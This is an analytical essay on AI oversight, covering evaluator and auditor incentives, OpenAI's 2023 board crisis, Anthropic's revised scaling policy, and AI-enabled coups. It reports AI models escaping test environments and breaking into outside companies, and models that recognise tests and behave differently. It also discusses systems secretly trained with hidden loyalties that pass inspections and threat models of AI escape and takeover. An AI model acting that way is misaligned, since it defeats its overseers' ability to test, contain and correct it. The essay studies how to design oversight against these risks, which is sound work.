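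One public testing body, Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), evaluates the most capable models before their release. It does not depend on developers' fees, which removes the auditor's usual reason for leniency, but it does need access to their models. If no law requires a developer to provide that access, the developer can respond to a harsh report by sending the next model late, allowing fewer days for testing, or sending nothing. If ministers expect the institute to test every important model, it may then soften its reports to stay on good terms with developers.

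Non-profit evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous abilities, face the same temptation if they need a developer's permission to test its models. Refusing the developer's money does not solve the problem, because an evaluator without access to new models has little to study. In Becker and Stigler's terms, continued access is a reward that the evaluator risks losing, but here the developer can withdraw it because the evaluator was honest.

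Anthropic's June 2026 proposal addresses part of this problem. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers would have to give an evaluator their most capable models and an unredacted risk report, and answer reasonable questions. The evaluator would publish its own review, including any disagreement with the developer's conclusions and whether the developer's redactions were justified. It would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish freely, including about how the developer had treated the evaluator. Pooled funding would keep the evaluator from depending on any one developer.

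These terms are better for the evaluator than those in Illinois, where the developer publishes the auditor's report and decides what to redact. But the developer would still choose which evaluator to engage, so it could replace a critical one. The right to complain in public helps only if someone acts on the complaint. Myerson's captains could restrain their ruler because they would all turn against him if he cheated one of them. Evaluators would have similar power if they all refused to replace one that a developer had dropped for being honest. That would be hard to maintain with a few evaluators competing for the same contracts.

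### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet through an unknown software flaw, and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. A contractor had mistakenly given a test environment internet access, which made the break-ins possible. The models took data from one company and installed malicious software at another. Freedman and Hadfield cite both cases to argue that the public knew about the failures only because the companies chose to reveal them.

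The two cases support this argument to different degrees. Hugging Face's security staff noticed the attack, so OpenAI could not have counted on keeping it secret. In Anthropic's case, nobody detected the break-ins when they happened, and the company could probably have kept its discovery secret. Disclosure stood to help its reputation, especially after OpenAI's disclosure, but a company with more to hide might have stayed silent.

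The Anthropic case also shows that hiring an outside firm does not by itself provide oversight. The contractor helped to run the tests, and its mistake caused the failure. A firm in that position has a reason not to look closely for its own mistakes, because it could lose the contract if it reported them. An auditor that also set up a developer's tests would have the same conflict of interest.

The new Illinois law probably would not have forced either company to report the break-ins. Its reporting duty mostly covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the break-ins apparently caused none of these. It also covers a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether an escape from a test environment qualifies. The annual auditor might also have missed the break-ins,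 because the audit has to assess the developer's safety plan and internal controls, and the Act does not require a search of the developer's records for unreported attacks.

A licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act would have had broader access, at least in the earlier draft. Access alone would not have been enough, since Anthropic had the records for months before it looked at them. Someone would also have had to pay the verifier to search the records and check that the search was done.

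### When the system is more capable than its auditor

Searching the records is much harder if the system can hide what it does. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, contrasts a tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending with today's leading AI models. The court tool is a simple statistical model, and only its maker's secrecy prevents outsiders from checking it. If a court ordered disclosure, any competent statistician could examine it. Leading AI models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it, so even full access to a model and its training records may not reveal how it will behave later.

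Rost rated six ways of governing AI and found that disclosure helped less as the gap in ability between system and overseer grew. He made all the ratings himself and offers the pattern as a hypothesis. The most capable systems in his sample also had some of the weakest institutions, so he could not tell whether the ability gap or the weak institutions explained the pattern.

The effect on an auditor's incentives follows from Becker and Stigler's rule. Suppose one AI system in five has a dangerous fault, and half of the faults that auditors miss come to light later. An auditor who doesn't look saves $1 million worth of work per audit. If a fault he missed comes to light, he loses a reward worth R, such as his licence. This happens to him 10% of the time. A diligent auditor who finds 80% of faults loses the reward only 2% of the time. Diligence thus reduces his risk by 8 percentage points,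 and R has to be at least $1 million ÷ 0.08, or $12.5 million. In general,

R ≥ *g* ÷ (*f* × *s* × *d*),

where *g* is what the auditor saves by not looking, *f* is the share of systems with a fault, *s* is the chance that a missed fault comes to light, and *d* is the share of faults that a diligent auditor finds. As systems become harder to understand, *d* falls.

| Faults a diligent auditor finds | Reward needed | His chance of losing it anyway |
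|---|---|---|
| 80% | $12.5 million | 2% |
| 20% | $50 million | 8% |
| 5% | $200 million | 9.5% |

In the last row, an honest auditor loses the reward almost as often as one who never looks. He would expect to lose $19 million on each audit despite having done nothing wrong, so he would have to charge at least that much extra or refuse the work. If capable systems also hid their faults better after release, so that only 10% of missed faults were discovered instead of 50%, every reward in the table would be five times as large.

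Secret tests like Rahman's also become less useful. When a system behaves safely in every test, a diligent auditor and an idle one both report that it is safe, so payments based on their reports cannot reward diligence. The government could submit a system in which its own experts had hidden a fault. This would give auditors a reason to look for faults of that kind, but not for faults that the experts do not know how to create.

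An insurer has an advantage here because it can refuse to cover a system it doesn't understand, or charge more to cover it, without first finding a fault. This advantage is limited to losses the insurer can afford to pay.

Auditors can also concentrate on safeguards they can check however capable the system is. An engineer can find out whether an AI model's test environment is connected to the internet, or who can copy the model's files, without understanding the model. In Rost's comparison, good institutional design seemed to improve the ability to correct or stop a system, and an institution's resilience under stress, more than it improved the public justification of decisions or people's power to challenge them. An ordinary inspection could have caught the kind of mistake the contractor made at Anthropic. The escape at OpenAI would have been harder to prevent this way, because the models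 got out through a flaw that nobody had known to look for.

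## Boards, governments and staff as enforcers over AI company leaders

An auditor can report that a developer left a test environment open to the internet, but someone then has to overrule the people who run the company. That is normally the job of the board of directors, which can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, then gave in and agreed to reinstate him four days later. Much of the evidence about those days is sworn testimony from 2026, when Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, took the company to trial, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose.

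### Moves that the board's rules left out

In 2023, OpenAI was a charity that controlled a profit-making subsidiary. The charity's board governed both and had a duty to make advanced AI benefit humanity. Most directors were independent and held no equity, according to OpenAI's (2023) announcement on the day of the dismissal. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no board seat. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, testified that she had thought the structure could resist pressure from investors (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

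But the directors relied on the chief executive, Sam Altman, to tell them what the company was doing. Helen Toner, another director, said she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and also a director, wrote a report that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Altman and the chairman, Greg Brockman, were also on the board, and the other four directors then voted unanimously to dismiss Altman (Piedmont Exedra, *Musk v. Altman Day 9*, 2026).

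Under OpenAI's rules, the vote was final. The table compares the legal game described by these rules with the true game the directors faced.

| Player | Move under the rules | Other moves |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Dismiss the chief executive and appoint another | Merge with a rival, or back down |
| Altman and Brockman | Accept the decision | Rally the staff, or join Microsoft |
| Interim chief executive | Run the company for the board | Work for Altman's return, or threaten to resign |
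| Staff | Work for the new chief executive | Threaten to leave together |
| Microsoft | Accept the board's choice | Hire Altman and anyone who follows him |

Hurwicz's true game includes illegal moves as well as permitted ones, but nobody at OpenAI had to break the law to defeat the board, because staff were free to resign and Microsoft was free to hire them. The directors mistakenly treated their own organisation's rules as the whole game. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the events for OpenAI and found that the directors had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company, according to OpenAI's published summary.

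The board announced Altman's dismissal on Friday 17 November and put Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, in charge. Brockman, whom it had removed as chairman but hoped to keep as an employee, quit the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that three more people left, including the director of research. The directors heard that Altman and Brockman were calling staff to say there had been "an evil coup".

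Murati had helped supply the evidence against Altman but was soon talking to him about his return, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. On 19 November the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming company Twitch. Shear threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing, as *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reports. The directors also discussed merging with Anthropic and making its head, Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI, according to Lopatto (2026).

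Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman, and it offered jobs to all of OpenAI's staff. More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back.

Microsoft's offer made leaving much less risky. In an invented example, a job at OpenAI is worth 10 to an employee if the company survives and 2 if it collapses. If she thinks it will survive with probability p, staying is worth 2 + 8p. A job she would have to find for herself is worth 4, so she leaves only if p is below 25%. A guaranteed job at Microsoft alongside her colleagues is worth 7, so she leaves if p is below 62.5%. Each person who threatens to leave also lowers p for everyone else.

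If the directors had refused to back down, they might have kept legal control of a company with hardly any staff while the research continued at Microsoft, where they had no authority. Sutskever testified that he voted to bring Altman back because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI. He also had a financial interest in the reversal. In 2026 he valued his holding at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

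### A failed check or a corrected mistake

Some people see the reversal as the defeat of an enforcer that had good reason to act. Murati testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). McCauley said the directors doubted they could trust what he told them. Sutskever explained his change of vote by citing the danger to the company, and did not say that Altman had turned out to be honest.

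Others think the staff corrected a bad decision, much as Hurwicz hoped voters would remove bad officials. Toner acknowledged that the board had not let Altman or Brockman give their side. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or a warning to those affected. It also found that worries about the safety of OpenAI's products had not caused the dismissal. It concluded that the directors were entitled to dismiss Altman but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

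Both sets of evidence come from interested parties. The committee that hired WilmerHale belonged to the new board, which took office as a result of Altman's return. The former directors were defending their own decision, and Musk's lawyers used their testimony in his unsuccessful lawsuit against the company.

The staff letter is poor evidence that the staff thought the board was wrong. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher, signed it and later accused OpenAI of abandoning its commitment to safety. According to Sarkari Forms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, she feared that the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. This was a reason to sign whether or not Altman had lied.

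The same threat could therefore have defeated a dismissal that followed a careful investigation, though better evidence might have persuaded some employees not to sign the letter. The directors had told the staff only that Altman was "not consistently candid", so people who had not seen the documents could not judge whether he deserved to be dismissed. Citizens in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model have the same difficulty when they cannot agree on whether an enforcer has failed.

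### Who controls OpenAI now

McCauley and another independent director resigned after Altman's return, and Campbell worried that their replacements had less experience in AI safety. OpenAI announced that the new board would include a non-voting observer for Microsoft. In March 2024 the board restored Altman's seat, added three directors, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for staff. The hotline addresses one weakness of 2023 by letting directors hear about problems from people other than the chief executive.

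OpenAI made a larger change in October 2025, when it became a public benefit corporation controlled by a charity called the OpenAI Foundation. A public benefit corporation must consider the public as well as its shareholders, but Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* points out that the board decides how to weigh those interests. The article also reports that OpenAI's latest tax filing dropped the word "safely" from its description of the mission. Directors who want to dismiss an executive for neglecting safety now have a less explicit mission to cite.

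OpenAI's foundation owns 26% of the company and Microsoft 27%, but only the foundation appoints the board (Pritchard, 2026, *Who Owns ChatGPT?*). Months earlier, the law professor Michael Dorff told Engadget that such an arrangement is more stable than relying on a majority of the shares (*OpenAI’s new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions*). A company can dilute an ordinary majority by issuing more shares, he explained, whereas a special class of stock can carry a lasting right to elect directors. Another law professor, Jill Horwitz, asked who would choose the directors in the long run and whether they would choose their own successors.

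The foundation and the company also share a chairman, Bret Taylor, so he would have to lead the foundation's scrutiny of a company board he chairs. In July 2026 the company added two finance executives to that board ahead of a possible public share offering, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*. The new directors may improve the accounts, but their experience has little to do with dangerous AI systems.

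The foundation now has far more to lose from a fight with the chief executive. At the end of 2025 it held about $140 billion of OpenAI's equity, and it gave away about $41 million during that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If dismissing a popular chief executive cut the company's value by 10%, the foundation would lose about $14 billion, more than 300 times what it gave away in 2025. Even a director who owns no shares might hesitate to impose such a loss on a charity.

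The restructuring made the foundation's legal power clearer, but the tactics that defeated the board in 2023 are still available. Staff can threaten to leave, and a rich competitor can offer to hire them.

### A pledge its maker could rewrite

A company can abandon a self-imposed rule without a struggle. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards that each level required (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). According to wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company had to pause training if its models became more capable before the safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this pledge.

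Hardly anyone outside the company could have enforced the policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a voluntary framework. Staff could have resigned, customers could have bought from someone else, and directors could have voted against the change, but none of them had a duty to do so. Illinois's law will make developers follow their published safety plans, but such a law helps only if developers cannot replace their plan with a weaker one.

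A pause could also have cost the developer far more than breaking its pledge. Suppose a six-month pause would cost $5 billion in lost sales, while breaking the pledge would cost $1 billion in lost trust. The pledge would then be worth keeping only when the safeguards were ready and no pause was required, so it would have no effect. The developer could have made the pledge binding with a version of Becker and Stigler's bond, by depositing $10 billion with an outside body that would keep the money if training continued without adequate safeguards. But that body would have to judge whether the safeguards were adequate, and it would gain $10 billion by deciding they were not.

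Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that promises by one company alone no longer made sense given the competition, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026). Firstpost reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation. In its new policy, quoted in Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* (2026), Anthropic argues that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on.

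What a developer gains by racing determines whether a promise that depends on rivals could replace the old one. Suppose two developers each earn 3 if both pause, and a developer that pauses alone earns 0. If continuing earns 2 whatever the other does, they are in the same position as the two permit officials, and each will pause if it is confident enough that the other will. A joint announcement might give them that confidence. But if a developer that continues alone captures the market and earns 5, it will continue even when sure that its rival has paused, so both need someone else to enforce the pause.

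Anthropic's complaint about regulation makes sense in the second case, and version 3.0 opens with recommendations for the whole industry. But a company that only wanted to avoid an expensive pause could have given the same explanation, so outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart from the announcement alone.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with promises to publish safety roadmaps and to issue risk reports every three to six months. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also provides for outside reviews of those reports. Outsiders can therefore see more of the company's reasoning than before, but its own leaders decide whether to pause. The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic now relies on arguments that merely seem reasonable to Anthropic. He also credits the original policy with leading OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt their own frameworks.

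A later edition of Anthropic's policy lists nine versions up to July 2026, four of them issued after version 3.0. Some revision is sensible when the technology changes quickly, but revisions also make it harder for staff, customers and journalists to agree on what would count as a breach, and without that agreement they are unlikely to act together.

### What the state could gain

If developers cannot bind themselves, the obvious remedy is for a government to bind them. State officials have already made OpenAI drop a plan. In December 2024 the company proposed that the charity controlling it give up that control. It abandoned the proposal in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who both later approved a revised structure. Voters elect both attorneys general, who could gain credit for protecting a charity and had no obvious use for OpenAI's models themselves.

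A national government has more to gain from controlling an AI company. Its leaders might want the systems for the army, surveillance, cyberattacks on other countries or their own election campaigns. They may prefer a developer who shares his systems with them to one who follows the safety rules, just as Myerson's autocrat kept a corrupt official who shared the proceeds with him.

In an invented example, a minister learns that a developer has broken a safety rule. He can punish the developer, or he can keep quiet in return for private use of its systems, which is worth 5 to him. If voters discover the deal, he loses his office, which is worth 20. He refuses the deal if the chance of discovery is at least 25%. Now suppose the systems help him so much in elections that he would survive a scandal half the time. The deal then reduces his expected loss from discovery to 10, so he refuses it only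 if the chance of discovery is at least 50%. Secrecy protects him further, since voters have little chance of hearing about a system that the government has classified.

Courts can discover things that voters cannot, because they can order people to hand over documents and testify under oath. But they usually act only after somebody sues, often years after the event. Murati, Sutskever and McCauley gave evidence to the jury two and a half years after the dismissal. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the jury found Musk had sued too late and that the judge accepted the finding. Neither ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk announced an appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026).

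The public still learned a good deal from the trial about how the company's leaders had behaved. It would learn less from a case about a military AI system if the judge agreed to keep the evidence secret. If a court ruled against the government, it would also depend on other officials to carry out the ruling, as Mailath and colleagues emphasised.

Genoa kept its podestà weak for a similar reason. His hundred soldiers could protect either clan from the other but could not take the city. A government that took over the leading AI developer could gain enough power to overcome the courts and rival parties that are supposed to restrain it. It would be less dangerous if it could only inspect developers, fine them and shut down their computers, although it could still threaten shutdowns to extract favours.

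### Leaders who no longer need supporters

Today, a ruler who wants to ignore the courts needs soldiers, police and officials to obey him, and they can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle in three ways. A head of state or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that follow only his orders. The head of an AI company could secretly train its systems to serve him, pass every test, and help him seize power after an army has adopted them. And a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, develop weapons and carry out cyberattacks.

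Myerson's model does not include AI, so applying it here is an inference. In the earlier example, a leader gained 3 by cheating one of his ten governors but lost 2 for each governor who stopped trusting him, or 20 if all ten knew.

Now suppose that AI systems can do 90% of what each governor contributes. The leader then loses only 0.2 if one governor stops cooperating and 2 if all ten do, which is less than the 3 he gains by cheating. The governors still meet, see everything and agree about what happened, but their threat no longer deters him. In this example, the court stops deterring the leader once AI can replace more than 85% of each governor's contribution, so he doesn't have to replace anyone completely.

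In Myerson's strong court, the captains can depose the ruler. If AI-controlled weapons obey the ruler, the captains can still refuse to fight for him but can no longer remove him.

Replacing a company's employees with AI systems would likewise help whoever controls the systems, who need not be the chief executive. OpenAI's board gave in because it could not replace more than 750 people. If AI systems had done most of their work, the employees' letter would have put much less pressure on the board, and the result would have depended on whose instructions the systems followed. A board that controlled them could have made the dismissal last, while an executive who controlled them could have ignored both the board and the staff.

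A leader who relied on AI in this way would also risk losing power to the AI systems themselves. A comment in the online discussion of the coups paper points out that someone who uses AI to seize power cannot easily use people to keep the AI under control at the same time. This risk would deter a cautious leader, but not one who trusted his systems too much.

### How soon supporters become replaceable

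Forecasts of when AI could do most human work differ by decades, and nobody has measured how much of a general's or a minister's contribution it could replace. In the calculation above, if 30% of each governor's work still requires a person, losing one governor reduces the leader's payoff by 0.6 and losing all ten reduces it by 6. The larger loss is twice what he gains by cheating, so the court still restrains him.

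Much of the work of holding a country is physical, such as guarding prisons, repairing vehicles, occupying buildings and keeping power stations running. Building an army of robots to do this work would take years, and other people could see it happening. The AI systems themselves need chips, electricity and maintenance, so the people who supply these could become the new captains. But there might be only a few of them, and a leader can bribe or threaten a few people more easily than an army.

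AI can do computer work without robots. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which would once have required skilled people. This is far from governing a country, but it suggests that some kinds of helper will become replaceable well before others. A chief executive may stop depending on his programmers before a president stops depending on his soldiers. If so, the staff of AI companies could lose their bargaining power first, while the people who own or command the systems still need them to agree on safeguards.

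### Systems that refuse unlawful orders

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to obey the law and refuse illegal orders, even when following those orders would serve the people they work for. The paper compares this with the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. An employee who commits fraud on his employer's orders is personally responsible for it. Without a similar rule for AI agents, an employer could get illegal work done by a machine that nobody can punish.

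*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) gives three reasons to doubt that the threat of punishment could replace built-in obedience to law. Developers may not want to build systems that a court could disable, because the developers would lose business. People may be unable to disable a system more capable than they are. And an AI agent's motives may be so unlike a person's that punishment has no effect on it. The article therefore considers agents that treat the law as a reason for action in itself. Hurwicz's intervenors had this attitude, but a developer would have to produce it deliberately in an AI agent.

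Copies of one AI system tend to behave alike, which could make AI agents more or less reliable than soldiers. Suppose a leader gives an illegal order to 100 officers, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing and reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is 99.4%. If the leader instead gives the order to 100 copies of an AI system that either all obey or, with 5% probability, all refuse and report it, the chance is only 5%. Governments can reduce this danger by buying from several suppliers, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, provided the suppliers' systems do not all share the same flaw.

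It may also be unclear which orders are illegal. When rival directors dispute control of a company, an AI agent has to decide whose instructions count before it can obey the law. A leader who controls the legislature can also make his orders legal. An AI that followed the courts would have helped to imprison Americans of Japanese descent once the Supreme Court had upheld the policy. Law-following AI therefore protects better against a leader who openly breaks the law than against one who takes control of the institutions that make it.

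A leader who can retrain the system can also remove its refusals. Several people could instead share control, so that nobody can change the system's instructions alone. Suppose there are five keyholders, including the leader. Each of the other four has an independent 20% chance of approving an abuse and a 10% chance of refusing a legitimate change.

| Approvals needed | Leader gets an abuse approved | Keyholders block a legitimate change |
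|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 18% | 0.4% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 5% |

A stricter rule prevents more abuses but makes it harder to correct a faulty system in an emergency. Both rows also assume that the keyholders decide independently. If the leader appoints them, or if they all expect him to win, the true risk of abuse could be much higher. OpenAI's executives had to guess in November 2023 who would win. The company's two boards have the same chairman today, so they may not decide independently either.

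Somebody also has to check that the system has no hidden instructions to serve its maker. This is harder than finding an ordinary fault, because whoever hid the instructions knows about the tests and has tried to defeat them. Rahman's method could help keep the inspectors diligent. One team would train some systems with a hidden loyalty and others without, and a second team would be paid for telling them apart. Success would show that the inspectors can find the kinds of loyalty the first team knows how to hide, but a company's best engineers may know how to hide other kinds.

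Checking that nobody has altered an approved system is easier. Each keyholder can store a digital fingerprint of the approved model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the fingerprint of the model in use. They can do this without understanding how the model works. But a leader who controls the data centre could show them the approved model and give his orders to a different one, so they would also need to know what the other machines are running.
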